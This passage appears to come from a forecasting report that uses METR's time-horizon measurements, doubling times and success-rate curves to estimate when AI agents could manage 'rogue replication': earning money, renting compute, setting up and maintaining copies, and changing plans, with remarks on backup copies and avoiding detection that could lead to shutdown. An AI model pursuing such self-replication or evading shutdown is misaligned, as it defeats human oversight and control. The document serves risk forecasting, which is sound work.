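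If many of METR's task lengths are uncertain, the tasks that look longest will tend to be ones it has overestimated. Barry thinks this probably inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. One correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to between seven and eight, but Barry is very unsure of the size of the effect and could not rule out either no reduction or a 60% reduction.

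This works against the effect of leaving out failures. Barry roughly estimates the correction at 25 to 40% downwards. Multiplying it by ErnestScribbler's increase for failed attempts gives a net change of between 23% down and 10% up. The result is only indicative, because the two analyses weren't designed to be combined, but it suggests that correcting for only one problem could be worse than correcting for neither.

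### Why the doubling time barely moves

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same assumption, but notes that its uncertainty ranges are too narrow as a result and that this "could be a big deal". ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 tested this by calculating how uncertainty about task lengths affects the horizons and doubling times. It included the uncertainty from failed attempts, from tasks with only a few successful times, and from tasks that no baseliner completed.

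The ranges around agents' horizons widened by only 14%, presumably because independent errors partly cancel when some tasks are rated too long and others too short. The choice of tasks matters more, and Barry says it often creates an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction.

Errors that all point the same way do not cancel, which is why a systematic error as large as the spread between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet even this has little effect on the doubling time, because every agent attempts the same tasks. If the true human times are all $k$ times METR's figures, an early agent's horizon $h_1$ and a later agent's horizon $h_2$ both rise by the same factor, and the number of doublings between them stays the same:

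$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{k\,h_2}{k\,h_1}\right) = \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)$$

The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, where the experts' estimates were much too low for the easiest fixes. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on that benchmark and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1, a stronger model, had 51 minutes on the benchmark and 39 on METR's tasks. The weaker model looked weaker than it was, which made progress look faster. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

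ErnestScribbler describes one such possible bias but could not test for it with the available data. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, whose speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are. If so, agents are improving faster than the trend shows.

Suppose METR underestimates the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest. Time horizons doubled about 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Correcting the error would add one more doubling, which shortens the doubling time by about 7%. For a forecaster who relies on a recent stretch of only five doublings, the doubling time could be off by 17%. The long trend is therefore much less sensitive to this bias than the recent, faster one.

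### Illustrative hours for rogue replication

The figures below are illustrative. The middle column is a rounded guess at how long a skilled newcomer would need for the longest part of each stage that can't be split up. The low and high figures are a quarter of that guess and four times it, because 80% of METR's estimates fell within a factor of four.

| Stage | Work to time | Low (hours) | Middle (hours) | High (hours) |
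|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money | One paid project, including finding the client | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Obtain computing power | The first successful rental | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Set up working copies | The first working copy | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| Keep the copies running | The hardest single fault likely to come up | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Change plans | One full review and replacement of a failed strategy | 40 | 160 | 640 |

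A few of these figures have some support. Kwa and colleagues describe eight-hour tasks as valuable software projects, so eight hours is a sensible low figure for paid work. The low figure for keeping the copies running is METR's 20-hour minimum for setting up a service that withstands hardware failures. That row covers only ordinary faults, not a determined effort to shut the copies down.

Changing plans is the longest stage in every column, so it sets the required horizon. With the same 40-hour starting horizon and 3.6-month doubling time as before, the low figure means agents already have an even chance of completing that stage. They would reach the middle figure after two doublings, in mid-July 2027, and the high figure after four, in mid-February 2028. These dates don't yet account for success rates, messiness or waiting time.

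If the middle figure should have been 320 hours instead of 160, the date moves from mid-July to late October 2027, which is one doubling time. The shift is the same wherever one starts. With a doubling time $D$, a required horizon $R$ and a current horizon $h_0$, doubling the hours changes the wait by

$$D\log_2\!\left(\frac{2R}{h_0}\right) - D\log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{h_0}\right) = D\log_2 2 = D$$

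Picking the stage with the longest estimate tends to overstate how long that stage would take, for the same reason that METR's longest tasks are probably overestimated. If each of the five stages would really take 100 hours, and the forecaster's estimates are as noisy as METR's, the longest estimate will typically be about 330 hours and the forecast date will be about six months too late. The bias is smaller if one stage is clearly longer than the others. The forecaster can correct for it simply by asking a second group of experts about the longest stage, without showing them the first estimate, and using their figure instead.

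## Where agents stand now and how fast the horizon grows

A forecaster who knows the required horizon also needs the best agents' current horizon and its doubling time. METR's latest measurements come from its 20 November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues report results from the newest task suite, Time Horizon 2.

METR's previous task suite had become mostly too easy for the best agents. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which test judgment. The lengths of the very long tasks are estimates, so if they are double the true lengths, agents' time horizons could be overstated by up to a factor of two.

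The reported figures used so far are a horizon of about 40 hours for the newest models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* also put growth at about ten times a year, based on METR's previous task suite, up from about three times a year before 2024.

These figures describe the best public models that METR has tested, and better models may exist. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, needs at least one to two weeks to measure it, and skips some releases. This matters for rogue replication because an escaped or stolen model might be unreleased. If that model is six months ahead of the public ones, the trend date is six months earlier.

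### Earlier suites and their doubling times

METR built its first two suites from the same three collections of tasks. SWAA consists of software tasks that take a person between a second and a minute. HCAST covers most of the range from a minute to 16 hours. RE-Bench consists of a few machine learning research problems, and people get about eight hours for each.

METR updated its original task suite, Time Horizon 1, to Time Horizon 1.1 by adding 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removing 15 and changing 53 of the rest. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let an agent pass without doing the work. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time.

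| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 (March 2025) | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1 (January 2026 comparison) | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |

The doubling time fell partly because recent progress has been faster. On Time Horizon 1, it was 196 days for all models up to late 2025, 165 days for models since 2023, and 109 days for models since 2024, which matches the 3.6 months that forecasters now quote. AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) saw the same pattern in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. However, estimates for shorter periods rest on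 fewer models, so one unusually good or bad release can change them considerably.

The rest of the fall came from changing the tasks. On Time Horizon 1, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. The new tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 lowered GPT-4's measured horizon to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings over the same 29 months, or one every 4.9 months.

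METR notes that 131 days is within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. A doubling time therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a forecaster shouldn't treat the difference between one suite's figure and the next as a change in the speed of AI progress.

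METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. On the old tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes under the new software, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164.

### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

METR can estimate an agent's 50% time horizon well if the task suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. If the agent succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, its success curve falls to 50% at a task length beyond any in the suite, so the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape.

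METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks behind its original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. On 8 May 2026, it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a warning about horizons above 16 hours. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

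METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its own results. It picks groups of related tasks at random, then tasks within each group, then runs of each task, and refits the curve each time. An agent's failures on long tasks keep its estimated horizon from rising. When a sample includes few of those failures, the curve doesn't fall to one half until far beyond the longest task. The lower end is more stable because many medium-length tasks show what the agent can do. This is why the interval for Mythos Preview runs from about half the 16-hour figure to more than three times it.

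Adding long tasks to the test suite makes horizon estimates less uncertain. The upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on Time Horizon 1, but only 2.3 times on Time Horizon 1.1, which has over twice as many long tasks.

For a dated forecast, the width of the interval matters more than the central figure. Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, so a forecast based on that model alone would have a range of almost ten months in the trend date, before any other uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, would give a range of 13 months.

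Saturation also makes it harder to tell models apart. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost entirely, so their horizons alone don't show that the later model was better. Any sudden acceleration or slowdown inferred from those two results would mostly be noise.

### How the analysis moves the numbers

The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few hard tasks. Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR began with a mistake in METR's own calculation. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, a common way to avoid fitting noise. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For an agent that succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so this inflated the horizons of the best models. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

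Barry then tried other reasonable choices. The table shows their effect, with the shift in the trend date calculated for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Trend date moves later by |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Up to 1.2 months |
| Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | 0.5 to 0.8 months |
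| Using only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 2.7 months |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 12 hours falls to 9 for Opus 4.6 | 1.5 months |

The last row is odd because the agent has a better record but a shorter 50% horizon. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and such failures are almost impossible under the logistic curve. The curve can fit them only if it is flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had made no mistakes on short tasks, METR's estimate of its 50% horizon would have been three hours shorter, but its 80% horizon would have almost doubled.

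Barry found that one slope shared by all agents predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each agent. Estimating each slope separately seems to add more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and used the shared slope as the starting point for their own models.

Most of Barry's changes lower the estimate of the current horizon, but their effects can't simply be added together, because several of them correct the same overestimate on the suite's longest tasks.

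### Why the pace is better known than the level

None of these changes affects the long-run doubling time much, just as errors in the human times had little effect in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A 20% cut to the latest models' horizons is about a third of a doubling, and removing that from the roughly 14 doublings since 2019 lengthens the doubling time by only about 2%.

That stability applies to one set of tasks and one period. Switching from Time Horizon 1 to 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortened the doubling time by over two fifths on the same tasks. The statistical error is small, but the forecaster's choice of task suite and starting year can nearly halve the estimated wait.

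The further away the required horizon is, the more an error in the doubling time shifts the estimated date relative to an error in the current horizon. When five doublings remain, a 20% error in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a twofold error in the current horizon. Starting from 40 hours, five doublings lead to a required horizon of 1,280 hours.

The illustrative middle figure for rogue replication was 160 hours, two doublings above the current horizon. Doubling or halving the estimate of the current horizon would move the date when agents reach 160 hours by 3.6 months, while a 20% error in the doubling time would move it by about six weeks. For a scenario this close, establishing what agents can do now deserves more effort than refining the trend. The exception is the choice between a doubling time of 3.6 months and one of seven, which would move the date by almost seven months.

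Estimating the current horizon from the fitted trend line instead of the newest model's result can reduce error from noise. The line is fitted to many models' results, so one lucky or unlucky result has less influence. Using the line does not reduce errors that all the models share.

### The criticism that the plot is easy to game

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* raised three objections to how people were using METR's results. Its author thought time horizons were a good idea but argued that investors and AI safety researchers were drawing conclusions the data couldn't support.

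The first objection was that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell during 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it had failed every task between two and four hours. There were only six tasks in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests. The author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. If so, that decision lowered the model's estimated horizon for software tasks in general.

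Commenters, including METR staff, largely accepted that there were too few tasks. One of the original paper's authors wrote that the limited number and distribution of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate or misread time horizons. But the shortage of tasks mainly undermines comparisons between individual models. One commenter recalculated every model's horizon using only its results on tasks of similar length, with no assumption about the overall shape of the curve. The intervals widened, but the trend stayed much the same.

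Another commenter looked at how often Opus 4.5 succeeded at tasks in each range of lengths. The model's official horizon was about four and a half months ahead of the trend, but the success rates suggested that its lead was only one or two months and that the rest came from the curve fitting. A forecaster who had made a catastrophe date four months earlier because of that one release would have overreacted.

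The second objection was that the tasks' topics are public. The paper introducing HCAST briefly describes each task, and those in the range that mattered are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. A company could buy or generate training data on the same topics and raise its horizon quickly. The author didn't accuse anyone of doing this to look good on the plot. But companies already train heavily on these subjects for commercial reasons, which made the author doubt that the results carry over to other work.

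Barry's comparison of public and private tasks partly answers this. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are fully public. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, so leaked answers don't explain the trend. Opus 4.6 had a large drop, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, where it succeeded every time on a problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem.

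The comparison can't rule out training on similar tasks, which would raise results on both public and private tasks. I find this the most persuasive of the three objections, though how much it matters depends on the scenario. Installing a model on a rented server is close to what companies train their agents to do, so METR's horizons are probably a fair guide to that stage. Finding a paying customer is less like that training, so the horizons need a separate adjustment for that stage.

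The third objection was that the horizon might contain little information beyond a model's average score. The author estimated horizons from average scores alone, assuming the same slope for every model, and got the same exponential trend.

The reason is fairly simple. A METR employee pointed out in the comments that the tasks are spread roughly evenly across doublings of length. An agent passes most tasks shorter than its horizon $h$ and fails most longer ones. If the shortest task takes $t_{\min}$ and the longest $t_{\max}$, its average score is roughly the share of doublings that lie below its horizon:

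$$\text{average score} \approx \frac{\log_2(h/t_{\min})}{\log_2(t_{\max}/t_{\min})}$$

There are about 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the score. The real results are close to this. By one commenter's figures, o3 scored 66% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%, a difference that should equal 1.5 doublings. On METR's Time Horizon 1, the two models' horizons were 1.6 doublings apart.

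A steady rise in scores therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon. The same commenter observed that a sceptic could plot the scores instead and say that a year of enormous investment had raised them by another ten points.

The trend is real even so. The METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth. Scores also kept rising, and longer tasks proved harder than short ones. Otherwise, the horizon would have meant very little. The post's author came to accept that the choice of curve didn't produce the exponential growth, but still considered the selection of topics a serious problem.

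The author had also suspected that the link between length and difficulty came mainly from the very short SWAA tasks. A commenter removed them and found that the success rate still fell by about 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of length, close to the 7.2 points with them included. Length now explained 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. One of METR's authors replied that a narrower range of lengths should produce this drop. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variation, even if it were a perfect guide to difficulty over a wider range.

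Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports the third objection in one respect. They calculated a general ability score for each AI without converting it into hours, then rescaled the scores to fit on METR's plot. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that what METR calls a time horizon may be a measure of general ability on its tasks.

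An average score would therefore rank models nearly as well as a time horizon does. A catastrophe forecast needs the conversion into hours, because nobody can compare a score of 75% with the work of setting up a copy of an AI model. The conversion is also less certain than the ranking, especially for very long tasks.

### The figures to carry forward

Opus 4.5 provides a rough check on the reported 40 hours. Anthropic released it in November 2025, and its horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 was 320 minutes. After a year of growth, that would have reached 18 hours with a doubling time of 207 days, 37 hours with 131 days, or 93 hours with 89 days, the Time Horizon 1.1 doubling time for models since 2024. The reported horizon is closest to the 131-day prediction. This is weak evidence for any exact doubling time, because the two horizons come from different task suites and METR's previous change of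 tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But it does suggest that horizons now double faster than the old rate of once every seven months.

Some forecasters estimate the current horizon indirectly, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites one such extrapolation, which gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. With a slope of 1, that means about 107 hours at 50%, and starting from 107 hours instead of 40 would make a date projected from the trend five months earlier. Naam rejects such figures because they are far longer than the horizons OpenAI and Google find in their own staff's work. Messiness explains much of that gap, but even for tidy software tasks, a figure based on METR's tests is better than one converted from another index.

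A reasonable starting point is therefore 40 hours, with a range of 20 to 80 based on Barry's factor of two for the choice of tasks.

A sensible central figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, with three months as the fast case and seven as the slow one. Three months is close to the 89-day figure, but the actual doubling time may be shorter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Seven months is the long-run average and allows for the possibility that the recent pace won't last.

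If the scenario requires a horizon of one work month, the trend reaches it in mid-July 2027 using the central figures, as calculated earlier. Starting from 80 hours with a three-month doubling time moves the date to mid-March 2027, and starting from 20 hours with a seven-month doubling time moves it to mid-September 2028. All three dates are for a 50% chance of success on tasks like METR's.

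## Choosing a success rate and seeing how it moves the date

The dates so far are when an agent would have a 50% chance of completing the scenario's longest stage in one attempt. The date is later if a single failure would end the scenario, because agents would need better odds, and earlier if one success in twenty attempts is enough. How far the date moves depends on how fast agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer.

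### Converting the horizon

On METR's logistic curve, the logarithm of an agent's odds of success falls by the same amount, $s$, each time the task length doubles. (This is the slope $\beta$ in METR's formula multiplied by $\ln 2$.) At the 50% horizon the log odds are zero, so the horizon at a success rate $p$ is shorter by

$$\text{number of doublings} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{s}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

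The average slope for METR's software tasks is 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 8 hours at 80%. Multiplying 2.3 by the time the horizon takes to double gives the delay in the trend date from requiring 80% success instead of 50%.

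| Success rate | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Times shorter | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 3.7 | 13 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 200 | 28 months | 54 months |

For the illustrative 160-hour stage of rogue replication, the central figures gave a date of mid-July 2027 at a 50% success rate, late March 2028 at 80%, mid-August 2028 at 90% and late October 2029 at 99%. The curve is symmetrical around 50%, so a 20% success rate brings the date forward by as much as an 80% rate pushes it back, and the same holds for 10% and 90%, and for 1% and 99%. A 20% chance at the 160-hour stage requires a 50% horizon of 32 hours, which the best agents already have.

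Most measured gaps are close to the calculated one. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a factor of four. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* listed the ratio for 12 OpenAI models, and ten of the ratios were between 4 and 6. A ratio in that range delays the date by 7 to 9 months at the faster doubling time.

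The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider for the newest models in METR's older data. The commenter's ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 10.6, and METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, also a ratio of about ten. If Opus 4.6's curve is accurate, the date for 80% success would be a year later instead of eight months later.

If a forecaster uses the latest model's own slope, the delay from requiring 80% success instead of 50% will probably be too long. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry points out that errors in the task lengths push 80% horizons down, because these horizons are more sensitive to long tasks that METR has labelled as short. When Barry corrected for these errors and gave every agent the same slope, Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons were 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio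 of 5.2, which is close to what a slope of 0.6 implies. Forecasters should therefore use one slope for all agents.

### The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, its position and its slope. In the January note, METR warns that better results on very long tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 97 minutes. If its successor does equally well on short tasks and better on long ones, the fitted 50% horizon might rise to 10 hours and the slope might flatten to 0.5. The 80% horizon would then drop to 88 minutes.

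An 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence about reliability on short tasks, and it adds little as a check on the 50% trend. In the 2025 paper, the two horizons doubled every 213 and 212 days, but any set of agents with roughly equal slopes would produce similar doubling times.

There is also some dispute over what "80%" refers to. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates an agent's success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two horizons agree at 50%. At 80%, the random-task horizon is about ten times shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave 80% horizons of about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's figure of 42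 minutes.

METR staff replied that their curve already mixes easy and hard tasks of each length, so its 80% horizon should be close to the random-task version. Barry had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, possibly because it used only tasks that people had completed. Assuming steady exponential growth, the reanalysis projects that agents will reach an 80% horizon of one work month in February 2029 for an average task and in October 2030 for a random one. Those dates use data from early 2026 and are now too late, but the 20-month gap shows how much the definition matters. A forecaster who knows only how long a stage takes should use the random-task version, because the stage may be unusually hard for its length.

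### Other curves

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves fit METR's results about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and failing any of them ruins it. An agent might then have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would decay like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon $h$ as the half-life:

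$$p = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad \text{horizon at success rate } p = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon and 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. These gaps are smaller than on the logistic curve, so agents reach high success rates sooner.

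Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which medical statisticians use when the risk of death changes with time. It adds a shape parameter, $k$:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}, \qquad \text{horizon at success rate } p = h\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/k}$$

The hazard is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their $k$ was no closer to people's. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard because of these results.

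| Curve | Success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 80% | 3.1 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Constant hazard | 90% | 6.6 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Constant hazard | 99% | 69 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 80% | 6.6 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 90% | 23 | 16 months | 32 months |
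| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 99% | 1,160 | 37 months | 71 months |

With the faster doubling time, choosing the wrong curve shifts the date by about four months at most if a scenario needs 80% success, but the shift can be 15 months if it needs 99%. With the slower doubling time, the shift at 99% can be more than two years. The shift may be even larger if both curves are fitted to the same data. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's, whereas the rounded values used here give about a sixth.

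We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models, and each fitted seven of them better. The curves are nearly the same for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart by counting very rare failures on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

The curves also give different success rates for very long tasks, which matters if agents can try many times. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard, 20% with the Weibull curve and 23% with the logistic curve. On a task 16 times as long, the rates are about 1 in 65,000, 1 in 39 and 1 in 12, respectively.

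### What a falling curve does not show

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences between tasks also produce a curve with $k$ below 1. The curve therefore can't show that agents tend to fail early, or that an agent that gets through the first hours will probably finish.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would succeed at about 4% of ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds at 25%, nearly all from the easier half. Someone who saw only the combined results would conclude that the hazard falls over time. Zhao proves that when a Weibull curve fitted to the combined results has a shape of 0.6, the shape within individual tasks could be any value of 0.6 or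 more, including values for which the hazard rises.

Repeated runs of the same task help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent's chance of succeeding twice at a task equals its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long, so the curves for one and two successes are one doubling of task length apart. In Zhao's model, a smaller gap means that the hazard rises within tasks. The gap was smaller than one doubling for all five leading models in Time Horizon 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The evidence from Time Horizon 1.1 is weaker, because the result held for nine of ten leading models on all tasks but for none of the ten on tasks with measured human times.

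These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't test. One is that the first hour of a ten-hour task resembles a one-hour task. If it doesn't, the results might only reflect that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. Testing this would require the same task at several lengths, which METR's suites don't include.

A forecaster can still use the curves to convert between success rates, since the curves describe how often agents succeed at tasks of a given length. But the curves are not evidence that AI copies which have kept themselves running for a month are past the period when they are most likely to fail.

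### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

All the 99% figures above come from extending a curve beyond the data. METR says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon. That number makes sense because an agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete 300 different tasks without a failure only 5% of the time, so a perfect record is fairly good evidence of a success rate above 99%. If each range covered one doubling, the 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours would need about 5,100 tasks, compared with the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1.

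The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them had broken instructions or faulty scoring, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. The tasks would need to be varied too, because a large set of similar tasks might leave out the kind that agents fail.

A forecast that requires 99% reliability should therefore give a range of dates that includes at least those from the three curves. It may be better to ask first whether the scenario needs 99%.

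### What sets the rate

The required success rate depends on what happens after a failure. A low rate per attempt is enough if the agent notices the failure, can try again and has lost little. But the first attempt has to work if a failure would go unnoticed or end the scenario.

Assume for now that attempts are independent and that the agent can keep trying. Let $p$ be its chance of success on each attempt, and $c$ the chance that, after a failure, it notices and is still free to try again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is

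$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,c}$$

Noticing failures can matter as much as skill. If $p$ is 23%, the agent eventually succeeds 75% of the time when $c$ is 90%, 37% of the time when $c$ is 50%, and 23% of the time when $c$ is zero.

In rogue replication, setting up a working copy has a high $c$, because the agent can easily check whether the copy runs and a failed installation on a rented computer costs little. Earning money also has a high $c$, because an agent that loses one customer can usually find another. Changing plans has a lower $c$, because the agent may take months to recognize a bad strategy and use up its money in the meantime. At any stage, $c$ is lower if a failed attempt would alert someone who could shut the agent down.

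If every stage has to work on the first attempt, each one needs a higher success rate than the scenario as a whole. With five equally long stages, an even chance of overall success requires 87% at each stage. On the logistic curve, this higher requirement delays the date by 11 months at the faster doubling time. Shorter stages add less to the delay because agents are already more reliable at them.

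Frequent small problems can be as demanding as one large project. Suppose a single copy of an agent has no backup and meets one fault a week that would take a person an hour to fix. To have an even chance of surviving a year, it must have a 98.7% chance of fixing each fault. That requires a 50% horizon of 52 hours with a constant hazard, about 150 hours on the logistic curve and over 700 hours on the Weibull curve. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, agents would reach those horizons in between one and 15 months.

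Backup copies greatly reduce this requirement, because a surviving copy can replace a failed one. They help less if they all run the same model, because a fault that one copy cannot fix may stop the others too.

### An example with retries

Take the 160-hour stage again and an agent with today's 40-hour horizon. The stage is two doublings beyond the horizon, so on the logistic curve a single attempt succeeds 23% of the time. If attempts were independent, five of them would include at least one success with probability

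$$1 - (1 - 0.23)^5 \approx 0.73$$

On the current trend, raising the success rate from 23% to 73% would take 3.7 doublings of the time horizon, or about 13 months. But at 23% per attempt, three independent attempts would already give a better than even chance of at least one success. On this reasoning, agents could probably manage the stage now.

But repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that they usually all succeed or all fail. Zhao cites a related result by Merlet Echavarría, that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is about 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If the attempts were independent, with a slope of 0.6, it would be nearly seven times shorter.

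Suppose the agent always succeeds at 15% of 160-hour tasks, always fails at 70% and has an even chance on each attempt at the remaining 15%. A single attempt then succeeds about 23% of the time. With five attempts, at least one succeeds about 30% of the time, and further attempts can't raise the rate above 30%. These shares are invented, but putting a typical correlation from Zhao's estimates for recent models into Zhao's model gives 33% for five attempts. Retries then make the date two or three months earlier, instead of 13.

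The correlation applies to attempts at the same task. An agent that fails to finish one freelance project can look for a different one, and its chances there are closer to independent. So it helps to count the separate ways of getting through a stage rather than the number of attempts. An agent can earn money in many ways and rent computers from many companies, but there may be only one way to fix a particular fault, and trying it twenty times won't help an agent that lacks the skill.

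Retrying has limits even when attempts are independent. *Agent economics*, a rough estimate of what agents' work costs, points out that under a constant hazard the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length, so cheaper attempts soon stop making up for a short horizon. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would need 16 attempts on average at a 160-hour task and about 65,000 at a 640-hour task. On the logistic curve, the 640-hour task would need only 12. A forecast in which thousands of copies succeed by retrying therefore depends heavily on the part of the curve where METR has the least data.

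### Measuring agents against people's success rates

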